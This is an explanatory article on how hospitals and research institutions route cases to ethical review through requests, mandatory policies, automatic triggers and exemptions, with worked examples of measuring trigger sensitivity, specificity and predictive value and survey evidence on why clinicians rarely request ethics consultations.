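# Rule-based triggers for ethical review in medicine and research, and their lessons for AI referral

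## What is a trigger for ethical review, and how is its accuracy measured?

Ethics reviewers at hospitals and research institutions see only some of the cases that raise difficult ethical questions, and rules often determine which ones. A trigger for ethical review is a condition, fixed in advance, that sends every case that meets it to a person or committee. One example is a patient's fifth day in intensive care. Other rules exempt cases from a review they would otherwise receive, and checklists leave the decision to the person filling them in. All three can miss a case that needed review or refer one that did not.

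Suppose a man has spent a week on a ventilator after a stroke. His doctors don't expect him to recover and want to withdraw life support. His daughter says he would have wanted every chance. The hospital has an ethics consultant who could meet with them, but the consultant will learn of the case only if a nurse, a doctor or the daughter asks for help, or if a hospital rule refers it automatically. Otherwise, the family and the doctors will have to settle the matter alone.

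Now suppose a sociologist wants to survey nurses about mistakes they have made at work. The university has a committee that reviews research on people, but federal regulations exempt many surveys. Someone has to decide whether this survey is exempt, and if they decide it is, the committee may never discuss what could happen to a nurse whose answers leak. At both the hospital and the university, whoever decides whether to deliberate usually knows less than the deliberation would have revealed.

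Ethics consultation is advice from a trained person or team on an ethical question in a patient's care. It began in the United States in the 1970s, when organ transplants, intensive care and life-sustaining machines raised questions that doctors had not faced before (Faihs, *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, 2025). Since 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them to have some mechanism for dealing with ethical issues in care as a condition of accreditation. Fox, Danis and colleagues surveyed a random sample of general hospitals in 2017 and 2018 and estimated that 86.3% had a consultation service (*Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, 2021). They estimated that hospitals nationwide handled about 68,000 case consultations a year, but the median hospital handled three. They defined a service as an individual or group that responds to questions from patients, families,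 clinicians or others who want to resolve uncertainty or conflict about values, which means that it acts only when someone asks.

In the US, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. Many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Unlike an ethics consultant, who gives advice, an IRB can stop a project. The federal regulation that governs IRBs, known as the Common Rule, appears in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the government's online text of its regulations (eCFR). An IRB has at least five members, including someone from a scientific field, someone from outside science and someone with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the study keeps risks to a minimum, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that the selection of subjects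 is fair. It can also require changes or reject the study.

### Triggers, exemptions and checklists

A trigger is a rule that sends a case to ethical review without anyone having to ask. *Do we understand the intervention?*, a 2019 paper on how to evaluate ethics support, describes a model in which a clinical ethicist joins a case once the patient has been in intensive care for five days. The ethicist reviews the case and talks to the patient, relatives and staff, looking for known sources of conflict, such as a patient who can no longer make decisions. If conflict seems likely, the ethicist tries to prevent it, perhaps by supplying information or raising the question of resuscitation early. The designers chose five days because, in their experience, longer stays tend to bring ethical difficulties.

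An exemption excludes some cases from review. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 1981) exempted broad categories of research from its regulations because they "normally present little or no risk of harm to subjects". Surveys and interviews were among them and still are, under conditions that mostly concern whether respondents could be identified, or harmed if their answers were disclosed. An IRB and the research-protection office of the National Institutes of Health deemed Fox and colleagues' hospital survey exempt.

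A checklist prompts a person to make a judgment. Public Health Ontario, a Canadian agency, cut a 47-item draft to a 20-item screening tool covering matters such as recruitment, consent and privacy. The tool helps its user find the risks in a project and settle on a risk level. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* (2015) explains that the agency made the tool because many projects labeled quality improvement or program evaluation carry risks for participants but, not being called research, may escape ethical oversight.

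The designs differ most in what happens to a case that nobody foresaw. Under a trigger, a case that meets no condition is not referred automatically. If a dispute breaks out on the second day in intensive care, the ethicist does not visit automatically, though someone may still request a visit. Exemptions have the opposite default. The Common Rule applies to all human-subjects research within its scope except the listed categories, so a new kind of study that fits no category goes to the IRB. With a checklist, the person using it decides, and considers an unlisted risk only if they happen to think of it.

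A closure rule fixes the outcome where the main rule gives none. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) uses the term in *Rules and the Rule of Law* and observes that such a rule leaves officials much less room for discretion. The Common Rule's default works this way, but only within the regulation's definition of research, which excludes journalism, oral history and public health surveillance, among other things. A project outside that definition gets no review unless another rule requires it, and Public Health Ontario intended its checklist to cover this gap.

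### Why every rule gets some cases wrong

No choice of categories will remove the errors, and Schauer's account of rules explains why. A rule replaces its purpose with a generalisation that is easier to apply. Legislators want only responsible people to drive, but responsibility is hard to test, so they set a minimum age of sixteen. The rule is over-inclusive, because it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive, because it lets some reckless adults drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not cover bears. Even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may give the wrong result in circumstances its makers could not have imagined.

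The five-day trigger is over-inclusive when it brings an ethicist to a patient whose family and doctors agree, and under-inclusive when a dispute arises on day two, before the trigger applies. A trigger that is too broad causes over-referral, but an exemption that is too broad causes missed cases, because it releases studies that needed review.

DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book on the same subject, stresses that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective. Schauer uses the term "particularistic decision-making" for treating every rule as a rule of thumb and dropping it whenever it gives a bad result. He contrasts this with following a rule even where it fits badly, which is what makes it a rule.

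One reason for following a rule even when it looks wrong is that this can lead to fewer mistakes overall. People who may set a rule aside when it looks wrong will sometimes misjudge that. Schauer asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten, even though a sensible person looking at any one of the six might have avoided it. Whether a rule is better depends on who would otherwise decide and how well, and Schauer insists that the answer varies between institutions.

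Schauer puts at least as much weight on power, because rules settle who gets to decide. A police officer may believe, perhaps correctly, that one unauthorised wiretap would do good, and many people would still deny that officer the authority to rewrite the rule. Schauer adds that the officer can be reasonable in wanting an exception and the system's designer reasonable in forbidding it, because the designer has to plan for all the officers who will be wrong. The same reasoning applies well to ethical review. A doctor who is one party to a dispute over life support is poorly placed to judge whether the dispute needs an outsider, and so is an investigator whose study could start sooner without a committee.

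In hospitals, a more practical argument for a fixed trigger is that it gives the same result whoever is on duty. The 2026 review *Trigger-Based Referral and Needs Assessment in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that relying on individual clinicians to call in palliative care (specialist help with symptoms and decisions in serious illness) often led to late and highly variable referral. Fixed triggers also help investigators plan, because they know in advance whether a committee must review a study. Schauer thinks the benefits of predictability and certainty are sometimes real but often overstated. Consistency also doesn't help if the trigger is poor, because it will miss the same kind of patient every time.

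### Counting missed cases and needless referrals

Judging whether a trigger does better than the people it replaces requires counting errors, and medicine has standard measures for that. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, defines the two basic ones, sensitivity and specificity. Applied to ethical review, sensitivity is the proportion of cases needing review that are referred, and specificity is the proportion of cases not needing review that are not referred.

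Take an invented hospital with 1,000 cases, of which 50 need ethical review, and a trigger with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Needed review | Did not need review | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referred | 40 (a) | 190 (b) | 230 |
| Not referred | 10 (c) | 760 (d) | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Sensitivity is the share of cases needing review that the trigger refers: a / (a + c) = 40 / 50 = 80%.
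- Specificity is the share of cases not needing review that it leaves alone: d / (b + d) = 760 / 950 = 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of referred cases that needed review: a / (a + b) = 40 / 230 = 17%.

The 17% can look like a slip, given the two 80s above it. But cases that do not need review outnumber the others by nineteen to one, and a fifth of 950 is a lot of cases. If p stands for the share of all cases that need review, then

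positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The same trigger's positive predictive value rises to 50% in a unit where 20% of cases need review and falls to about 4% where only 1% do. So if a hospital copies a trigger from elsewhere, the share of flagged cases that need review may be very different, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

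Overall accuracy, the share of all cases handled correctly, is a poor guide when few cases need review. This trigger handles 800 of the 1,000 cases correctly. A hospital that never referred anyone would handle 950 correctly but miss all 50 that needed review. Comparing six mistakes with ten can also mislead, and Schauer says in a footnote that we should compare how often mistakes happen multiplied by the harm they do. The number of needless referrals worth accepting to avoid one missed case depends largely on how scarce the reviewers are.

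A high sensitivity doesn't mean much by itself. A hospital that picked 80% of its cases at random for review would also reach 80% sensitivity, on average, with a specificity of 20%. With random referral, the two figures add up to 100% on average, whatever share of cases is picked, so a useful trigger has to beat that sum. Bossuyt and colleagues also warn that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting and with the standard that researchers use to decide who really had the condition.

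### Who says that a case needed review?

The example assumed that 50 cases needed review. Diagnostic researchers establish whether a patient has a condition by using a reference standard, the best available method for doing so. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, point out that most conditions have no single error-free test. The problem is greater in ethical review, because whether a case needed it is partly a judgement about what matters and how much, and reasonable people differ. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, and a trigger may look accurate against one substitute but not another.

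Expert opinion is probably the most direct standard. A panel reads case files and decides which ones should have gone to review. Diagnostic researchers do much the same when they lack a good test, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) includes panel diagnosis in its review of methods. A panel can read the files of patients nobody referred, so it can find missed cases. Its verdict shows what informed people would have wanted, given the file, but a file may contain nothing about a daughter who stopped arguing because she saw no point. Panel members should also not know which cases the trigger picked out, since this could sway them. Statistical methods can correct for a flawed standard, but the simplest ones in that review require the standard's own sensitivity and specificity, and measuring those for a panel of ethicists would require a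 better standard than the panel.

Later conflict is easier to observe. A hospital can count the unreferred cases that ended in a complaint or a standoff, and a cluster of them is good evidence that the trigger misses something. But this count leaves out patients who had no family and could not speak up for themselves, because nobody disputed the decision, however bad it was. Scoring referred cases by later conflict can also mislead, because the consultation may prevent the conflict that would have shown it was necessary. Suppose all 50 cases in the example would have ended in conflict, and consultation prevented it in 30 of the 40 referred. Twenty conflicts remain, ten of them among referred cases, and the trigger's measured sensitivity drops from 80% to 50% because the consultations worked. Diagnostic researchers try to avoid a related problem by applying the test and the reference standard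 close together, before the patient's condition can change, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain.

Researchers can also ask people whether they needed help. In *Assessment of Clinical Palliative Care Trigger Status vs Actual Needs* (Cox, Ashana and colleagues, 2022), relatives of 257 intensive-care patients scored their palliative care needs. Clinical triggers identified serious need, defined as a score of at least 30 out of 130, with 45% sensitivity and 55% specificity, no better than chance. Of the relatives, 34% reported scores that high, but 78% would have qualified if one very pressing need had been enough. Reports like these reveal people who want help and are not getting it, but the study had to exclude patients with no relative available, and families cannot report problems they don't know about. Researchers can survey staff as well. *The need for clinical ethics consultation*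 (Filippini, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) received replies from 73 of the 84 staff of an Italian intensive care unit, but a survey of that kind measures demand for a service and cannot identify the patients who needed it.

For research, the natural substitute is the committee's own decision. If the members demand changes, the review was presumably worth having. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed an exercise in which 15 English committees read the same application, for a trial of Chinese herbal medicine against recurrent urinary infections. Nine gave provisional opinions, which ask for changes or clarification before approval, and six gave unfavourable ones. The minutes contained 130 distinct themes, only eight of which came up in more than half of the committees, so one committee's objections are a weak guide to another's.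 The committees probably disagreed more about outcomes than they normally would, because they could not question the researchers. But none was ready to approve the study as it stood, so all 15 agreed that it needed review. This agreement gives some support to scoring a trigger by committee decisions, although a routine survey would be a harder test than a contentious trial.

Another drawback of committee decisions is that they exist only for cases that reached a committee. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues use the term verification bias for the distortion that results when researchers evaluate a test only on people whose condition they have confirmed. Suppose the reviewers in the invented hospital examine only the 230 referred cases. They will find the 40 that needed review and correctly report a positive predictive value of 17%. But they will learn nothing about the ten missed cases, and if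 they calculate sensitivity from the referred cases alone, they will get 40 out of 40. To find missed cases, they would have to examine some of the other 770 files, and a random tenth of those, 77 files, would contain one missed case on average.

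## How does a hospital case reach an ethics consultant, and which cases never do?

A hospital case reaches an ethics consultant when somebody asks for help, a policy or law requires a consultation, an automatic trigger sends the case, or the consultant seeks it out. Each route depends on a different person acting first, and cases are missed at a different point in each.

### Four ways in

The daughter of the man on the ventilator wants him to have every chance, and his doctors want to stop. If the hospital relies on requests for consultation, a nurse troubled by the dispute has to recognise it as an ethical problem, know that the hospital has a consultation service, find out how to reach it, and decide that calling is worth any friction with the doctor in charge. If the nurse stops at any of these steps and nobody else calls, the consultant never hears about the man.

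Formal barriers to requesting an ethics consultation have almost disappeared in the United States. In the national survey by Fox and colleagues, every hospital with an active service reported that anyone involved in a case could request a consultation. Only 2.4% required permission from the attending physician (the senior doctor responsible for the patient), down from 9% in 2000. But 55.1% still required someone to notify the attending physician beforehand, so a nurse in those hospitals cannot request a consultation without the physician knowing.

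Families have the same right to ask for a consultation, but they first have to know the service exists. In a survey by Ulrich and colleagues, 19% of children's hospital ethics committees said patients and families are not informed about the service, according to Relias Media's *Many Ethics Committees Are Not Following AAP Guidance*. Some families don't learn of a consultation even when it happens. Only 25.3% of the services in the national survey had to notify the patient or the surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who can't. While 91.2% of services often or always spoke individually with clinical staff, 70.0% did so with patients or relatives.

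When hospital policy requires an ethics consultation in certain situations, clinicians don't have to decide whether one is worthwhile. A clinician still has to know the policy, recognise that it covers the patient's situation, and call the consultant. The person judging whether the case fits may be the one who would rather not involve a consultant.

An automatic clinical trigger, such as the fifth day in intensive care, uses a fact that the hospital already records. Staff or software count the days, so a case can be referred without anyone finding it troubling. Patients still go without review if they never meet the condition, if they die or leave before they would have met it, or if their names reach the ethicist on a list that nobody has time to work through. Researchers have tested such triggers in trials and cohort studies.

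The fourth route starts with the ethicist. *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'* (Kogetsu and Koimizu, 2024) describes two versions, each used at a different Japanese hospital. At the first hospital, the ethics team visits most departments once a month and asks staff whether anything is bothering them. A designated nurse in each department collects cases beforehand, and nobody has to explain what makes a case an ethical one. When the rounds began, staff usually answered "nothing in particular". After four years and more than 40 rounds, many departments brought something to discuss.

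In the second hospital, the ethicists read the notes of every patient in the emergency department and intensive care unit once a week. They look for patients and families who haven't received enough information, problems in how decisions are being made, and dilemmas the medical team can't resolve alone. If they find any of these, they contact the staff and arrange a meeting.

Rounds depend on the nurse who gathers the cases, so a department with an unobservant nurse will seem to have no problems. Reading the notes covers every patient in the chosen departments, but staff may never record a quarrel between a doctor and a nurse. Reading them also takes a lot of work and exposes private records to people outside the treating team, which Kogetsu and Koimizu think a hospital should explain and justify in advance. They do not report how many cases either method found that would otherwise have gone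 unnoticed.

### Which situations hospitals single out

The best information on mandatory policies comes from Neal, Pearlman and colleagues (2020), in *Policies for Mandatory Ethics Consultations at U.S. Academic Teaching Hospitals*. In 2016 and 2017, they approached the main teaching hospitals of the 50 top-ranked US research medical schools, and 36 took part. Half of them (18) had at least one policy requiring an ethics consultation for adult patients, but only 12 of the 18 had it in writing. A new doctor at one of the other six could easily break the rule without knowing it existed.

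Seventeen hospitals listed their triggers, 20 in all. Nine concerned families who request potentially inappropriate treatment, and seven concerned patients with neither the capacity to decide nor anyone to decide for them. The remaining four had little in common:

- organ donation after the heart has stopped
- starting extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs
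- refusing to replace a heart valve in a patient with a bacterial infection of the heart
- taking sperm from a man who has died

These are elite hospitals that see many hard cases, so the 50% figure is probably too high for US hospitals in general. It may be too high even for elite hospitals, since the share would be 36% if none of the 14 that didn't take part had a policy. Neal and colleagues also asked only what the policies were, not whether staff followed them.

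"Potentially inappropriate" describes a treatment that has some chance of doing what the family hopes for, but that clinicians believe they should not give, for ethical reasons. A typical example is keeping a man on a ventilator when his doctors see no prospect of his waking up. The ventilator keeps him alive, and the dispute is about whether that is worth doing. Five critical care societies set out how to handle such disputes in a joint statement, *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015). They recommend bringing in expert consultants early, while agreement is still possible. If the dispute persists, the hospital should tell the family how the process works, obtain a second medical opinion and have a committee from several professions review the case. It should also look for another institution willing to give the treatment, and it should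 tell the family how to appeal to an outside body. The hospital should act on the decision only after taking all these steps.

No review happens until a doctor describes a treatment as inappropriate, and two doctors can describe the same treatment differently. According to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (2016), the joint statement gave examples of potentially inappropriate treatments but no clear definition, which the society then set out to supply.

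Patients with no capacity and no surrogate, whom clinicians call unrepresented, have nobody to disagree with their doctors, so a voluntary system loses its most motivated caller, the relative who objects. In 2020 the American Thoracic Society and the American Geriatrics Society recommended that a multidisciplinary committee, rather than a single clinician, oversee decisions for these patients in intensive care. Neal and colleagues had finished their survey by then, so the hospitals without such a policy were not ignoring that advice. However, the 2015 statement on treatment disputes had been out for at least a year, and only nine triggers addressed such disputes.

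### A mandate in law: Texas

Texas requires some reviews by law rather than leaving them to hospital policy. Its Advance Directives Act has long included a procedure for disputes over life-sustaining treatment, which the Texas Legislature's act *relating to advance directives, do-not-resuscitate orders, and health care treatment decisions* rewrote in 2023. The procedure covers patients who are incompetent or cannot communicate. If the attending physician refuses to honour such a patient's advance directive (instructions the patient left for their care), or a treatment decision made by the patient or on the patient's behalf, an ethics or medical committee must review the refusal.

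The procedure runs as follows when the family wants treatment to continue.

1. The physician refuses. The hospital keeps the patient on life-sustaining treatment while the review goes on.
2. The hospital gives the person responsible for the patient's decisions at least seven days' written notice of the committee meeting. Before 2023 it was 48 hours.
3. That person attends, with close relatives and up to four others, who may include a lawyer, and can argue for the treatment. The committee then deliberates without the family or the treating doctors, and the attending physician can't be a member.
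4. The committee may not judge the patient's quality of life. It has to consider, among other things, whether the treatment would only prolong dying, whether it would cause severe pain that outweighs its benefit, and whether it fits the prevailing standard of care.
5. If the committee agrees with the physician, the hospital keeps trying to transfer the patient to someone willing to give the treatment. It must continue life-sustaining treatment for 25 days after a formal notice. The old period was ten days.
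6. After that, the physician and hospital no longer have to provide it, although they must usually continue artificial nutrition and hydration. A court can extend the 25 days only if it finds a reasonable expectation that a willing provider will turn up.

Unlike an ethics consultant, the Texas committee can allow a physician to end treatment over the family's objection. The rule that guarantees the family a hearing therefore also gives the physician a way to prevail, and the family may have reason to dread the review. Only the physician's refusal triggers it. The statute does not require review when a doctor believes the treatment is harming the patient but keeps giving it for months, or when a doctor and a daughter agree to stop treatment that the patient would have wanted.

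### Should hospitals make consultation compulsory?

David Hwang, a neurologist who worked on the survey with Neal, thinks that without a mandate too much depends on which physician is on duty. He imagines a patient with a devastating brain injury whose family wants aggressive treatment that the clinical team opposes. One doctor might call the ethicists at once, while another might decide that the treatment is not an option, leaving the family to give in or find a lawyer. A mandate brings in people outside the dispute, whichever doctor is on duty.

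James Kirkpatrick, who teaches bioethics at the University of Washington, concedes that consultants sometimes answer a question someone should have asked, and that early help can keep both sides from hardening their positions. But Kirkpatrick worries that compulsory consultation would become impersonal for both the clinicians and the consultant. Hospitals let doctors decide when to call other specialists, and Kirkpatrick sees little sense in having stricter rules for ethics than for coronary angiography (an X-ray of the heart's arteries). The alternative would be to teach clinicians where ethicists can help and let them decide when to call one.

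The comparison with angiography fits some of the triggers on Neal's list better than others. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs a heart examination usually doesn't disagree with the patient about it. In a dispute over life support, the doctor is one of the parties, so the comparison fails. Kirkpatrick's point is much stronger for starting a patient on a heart-lung machine, where everyone may agree.

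Education can help nurses who don't know the ethics service exists, but it won't do much for a nurse who knows how to call it and expects the surgeon to be furious. A rule lets that nurse say that the hospital requires the call.

Tim Lahey, who directs clinical ethics at the University of Vermont Medical Center, has a practical objection to mandates: clinicians may come to see ethicists as outsiders who police them and slow them down. His hospital does have a mandate, for abortions considered at 22 weeks of pregnancy or later. The ethicists asked clinicians for their views while drafting it and tried to make sure the reasons were convincing and the process quick. So Lahey's worry seems to be a reason for having few mandates and explaining them well, rather than for having none.

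If Lahey is right about resentment, a mandate could reduce the number of voluntary requests a service receives, which would matter a great deal because no list of situations covers everything. Kirkpatrick mentions the opposite possibility, that compulsory calls get clinicians into the habit of making voluntary ones. A hospital could check by counting the requests that fall outside the policy before and after introducing it. Neither Lahey nor Kirkpatrick cites such a count, and Neal and colleagues did not collect one.

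### How often anyone asks

Voluntary requests are rare in most places where researchers have counted them. The national figures from Fox and colleagues do not show the very large differences between hospitals.

| Hospital beds | Hospitals with a consultation service | Median case consultations a year | Services with no case consultation that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–99 | 76.0% | 1 | 27.3% |
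| 100–199 | 96.1% | 4 | 7.1% |
| 200–299 | 97.6% | 6 | 3.1% |
| 300–399 | 95.6% | 14 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 97.7% | 26.5 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 97.9% | 32 | 0% |

The small hospitals in the top row make up half of all US general hospitals. When those with no ethics consultation service are included, only 55.3% of these small hospitals handled at least one case in a year. The national number of cases nearly doubled between 2000 and 2018, but almost all of the increase came from hospitals with at least 400 beds. The median number of cases did not change among the other nine-tenths of hospitals.

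Italian ethics committees seem to receive even fewer requests. *Clinical ethics consultation among Italian ethics committee* (De Panfilis, Merlo and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the country's 95 committees, and 71 replied. Of the 48 that offered consultation, 25 received no request in 2016 and another 14 received one or two. These numbers are especially small given that each committee served about 13 clinical centres on average. But the committees exist mainly to review clinical trials, and advising on patients is optional. Some regions had also set up separate bodies for clinical questions, so a few of the 25 may have had no requests because doctors went to those bodies instead.

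Nagao and Takimoto (2023) found in *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Japan* that 70% of services received one to ten requests a year and 8.8% had never received any. Only 12% of the hospitals they wrote to responded, and hospitals with a working service were probably more likely to reply. They cite an earlier survey by Dowa and colleagues in which about 40% of hospitals had never had a request.

Hospital-wide totals include many patients with simple problems, such as a broken wrist, so counts among patients facing harder decisions are more informative. Boss, Falck and colleagues (2018) studied 385 children in six US academic hospitals who had chronic critical illness, meaning that they depended on intensive medical support for long periods. Relias Media's *Too Few Ethics Consults for Children With Chronic Critical Illness* reports that 12% received a palliative care consultation and fewer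 than 1%, or at most three children, received an ethics consultation, although all six hospitals had an ethics committee. Decisions about life-sustaining treatment are common for these children, and the benefit is often unclear, so it's hard to believe that only three would have benefited from outside help, but Boss and colleagues did not establish how many needed it.

German neonatal units have a similar pattern. In *Utilization and Evaluation of Ethics Consultation Services in Neonatal Intensive Care*, Göbert, von Blanckenburg and colleagues (2024) surveyed the heads of paediatric departments, and 81 responded (38%). About 91% had access to a consultation service. Of these, 54% used it rarely (every four to six months) and 16% never used it. Yet the department heads gave ethics consultation an average of 7.9 out of 10 for helpfulness, and even the non-users gave it 6.6.

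### Why staff don't ask

At the University of California San Diego, anyone caring for a patient can page the ethics consultation service at any hour. The service handles about 115 consultations a year in hospitals with 808 beds. In 2019 the ethics committee sent a survey to about 3,800 physicians, nurses and advance practice providers (clinicians such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Cederquist, LaBuzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests among physicians, advance practice providers*, report that between 85% and 92% of respondents in each group had faced an ethical dilemma at work. But only 51% of the physicians, 45% of the advance practice providers and 35% of the nurses had ever requested a consultation.

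The survey asked those who had never done so to pick their reasons from a list.

| Reason for never asking | Physicians (73) | Advance practice providers (18) | Nurses (65) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never felt the need for help | 41.1% | 22.2% | 26.2% |
| Did not know the service existed | 32.9% | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Did not know how to contact it | 16.4% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Thought it would slow or complicate decisions | 9.6% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
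| Thought the attending physician would disagree | 2.7% | 16.7% | 16.9% |

The second row of the table surprised the ethics committee, which had thought it was well known. Most respondents had worked there for more than five years. Only 10% of the physicians and 5.5% of the nurses returned the survey, and people with no interest in ethics probably deleted the email. A larger share of staff may therefore be unaware of the service than the table shows.

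The last row is the most useful for spotting missed cases, since it records people who considered calling but held back because of someone senior. One nurse wrote that ethics was "powerless in the face of powerful surgeons", and another had not known that nurses could call. The groups are small (11 nurses gave this reason), but the difference between nurses and physicians is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all written policies now let staff call without permission, but that evidently doesn't ensure that they will.

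The first row is harder to interpret. A physician who never felt the need for help may have handled every dilemma well or failed to notice some. Cederquist and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which, and nobody could tell from a survey of the physicians themselves.

Clinicians elsewhere give some of the same reasons and add others. Respondents told Göbert and colleagues about hierarchy, lack of time and the difficulty of bringing several professions together. About a third of the German respondents who described obstacles said that the consultants didn't know enough about newborns. One unit had given up on its hospital's committee for that reason and developed its own procedure with obstetricians and a university hospital. In the United States, Erica Salter, a bioethicist at Saint Louis University, told Relias Media that some clinicians take a consultation as a challenge to their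 integrity. Salter's colleagues make regular rounds in children's intensive care and oncology, partly so that staff know them before a crisis.

### Cases that arrive late

A case can also reach the consultant after much of the harm has happened. Mahadevan, Azizi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*, studied all 236 patients whom treatment teams referred to the ethics service at the University of California, Irvine, between 2017 and 2021. The median wait from admission to consultation was seven days for English-speaking patients and 20 days for Spanish-speaking patients. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age. Vietnamese speakers waited a median of 12 days, but the difference from English speakers could have been due to chance.

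Only 30 of the patients spoke Spanish, and the records do not show why they waited. Perhaps staff were slower to notice disagreements voiced through an interpreter, or families didn't know what they could ask for. A trigger based on length of stay would have reached both groups on the same day of their stay, which is one of the better arguments for using one. If language can delay a request by two weeks, it may well prevent some requests altogether, but the study can't show this because it covers only patients who had a consultation.

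### Why low use is weak evidence of missed need

The barriers to consultation are real, but low counts alone can't show that hospitals miss most of the cases that need an ethicist, because nobody knows what the right count would be. Glover, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Volume Should Healthcare Ethics Consult Services Have?*, point out that no standard method exists for deciding how many consultations a service should perform. They propose adjusting the volumes that services report for the size of the hospital and how sick its patients are. A hospital can use this method to see whether its volume is unusual, but if most services are missing cases, a hospital with an average volume is missing them too.

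The number of consultations also depends heavily on who is available to do them. In a second analysis of their national survey, Fox and colleagues found that a hospital's size, location and teaching status were associated with its consultation volume mainly through staffing, especially the number of full-time ethics staff. They call ethics consultation "supply-sensitive care", a term for services that people use more where more are available. A hospital that hires an ethicist will probably see more consultations the next year, even with the same patients. Some of the extra cases would have been missed before, and others may be ones the ward could have settled itself. Either explanation could fit the Japanese rounds, where "nothing in particular" gradually gave way to a supply of cases.

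Thaddeus Mason Pope, a law professor who works on treatment disputes, observes in *Policy on Inappropriate Treatment Used in 25% of Ethics Consults* (2021) that community hospitals also often transfer difficult patients to academic centres. At the hospital the article describes, 42 of 178 ethics consultations used its policy on inappropriate treatment. A small rural hospital with one consultation a year may have transferred its other hard cases, and the ethicist at the receiving hospital would have counted them.

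Staff also discuss some ethical problems without recording a consultation. Carter and colleagues argue in *Why Are There So Few Ethics Consults in Children's Hospitals?* that these hospitals contain many "moral spaces", where staff talk through such problems informally, so few cases need a formal consultation. They want ethicists to create more of these spaces. Clinicians and committee members in Italy also told De Panfilis and colleagues that staff often deal with ethical questions in their daily work, but the study interviewed only four people. Göbert and colleagues doubt that informal discussion explains the German figures, since their respondents named so many obstacles.

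A ward round where everyone speaks freely may work as well as an ethics consultation, or better. But informal staff discussions usually leave out the family, and they won't help a nurse who kept quiet because of the attending physician, who is probably leading the discussion. The reasons people give for not requesting a consultation are therefore better evidence of missed cases than the number of people who request one. If a nurse saw a problem and wanted help but was afraid to call, at least one informed person thought the case needed review. However, Cederquist and colleagues counted people rather than cases, so their survey can't provide a rate of missed cases.

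Hospitals must now report each review under the Texas procedure to the state, but the counts are weak evidence of how often disputes arise. In *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), Texas Health and Human Services said it had received no reports between September 1, 2023, when the new law took effect, and the end of that year. That zero means almost nothing, because hospitals have 180 days to report after notifying the family, so a report on even a first-day case wasn't due until the end of February 2024. But Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) notes that later reports also show almost no hospitals using the procedure, and its author believes the disputes are as common as ever.

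One explanation on the blog is that hospitals resolve the conflicts informally, through better communication, ethics consultations and time-limited trials of treatment. According to the blog, 95% of conflicts can be resolved this way. Another explanation is that surrogates give in. Families whose conflicts were resolved informally got help without the formal review, but surrogates who gave in did so before the law that was supposed to protect them applied. The state would receive the same number of reports either way, so someone would have to ask the families to find out which explanation is right.

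## Do mandatory and automatic triggers find the patients who need help?

A hospital that makes ethics consultation compulsory will usually get more consultations, but some patients who need one may still go without, and those who get one may be no better off. Studies of triggers tend to measure one of uptake, accuracy or benefit and draw conclusions about the others. Uptake is how many patients receive a consultation. Accuracy, measured by sensitivity and specificity, is how well a trigger separates patients who need a consultation from those who don't. Benefit is whether the consultation improves anything for patients, families or staff.

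A trigger can do well on one measure and badly on another. A hospital that sent every patient to the ethicist would have complete uptake and no missed cases, but the ethicist would spend most of the week with patients who didn't need one. Even a trigger that picked exactly the right patients wouldn't help them if the consultant had nothing useful to offer.

### More consultations

The clearest example of increased uptake comes from palliative care. Researchers at the University of Rochester drew up criteria, such as cardiac arrest or cancer that had spread, for patients in a medical intensive care unit who might benefit from a palliative care consultation. According to the abstract of *Proactive palliative care in the medical intensive care unit* (2007), the criteria selected seriously ill patients at high risk of dying. NEJM Clinician reports that 65 patients met the criteria in the first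 four months, and their attending physicians requested a consultation for five of them (8%). Over the next seven months the consultation was automatic, and all 126 patients who met the criteria received one. This increase shows that the unit applied its criteria, but not whether the criteria identified the right patients.

The evidence for mandatory ethics consultation is mostly of this kind too. Half of the US teaching hospitals in the survey described earlier had such a policy, but few hospitals have published the results. At Columbia University Medical Center in New York, Romano and colleagues (2009) counted 84% more ethics consultations in 2007 than in 2000. They saw the rise as a success for the hospital's mandatory policy and thought that working with ethicists might have taught physicians when to call one. It is hard to tell how much of the rise the policy caused, because consultations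 were also increasing at large US hospitals generally, though probably more slowly.

Columbia's intensive care units had 168 consultations in the year from August 2006. The policy required 108 of them, and staff requested the other 60 for cases it didn't cover. If all 60 were worthwhile, the policy alone would have found at most 64% of the cases that needed help, and fewer if there were others in which nobody asked. Staff also kept making voluntary requests under the mandate, but we would need a count from before the policy to tell whether they made more or fewer.

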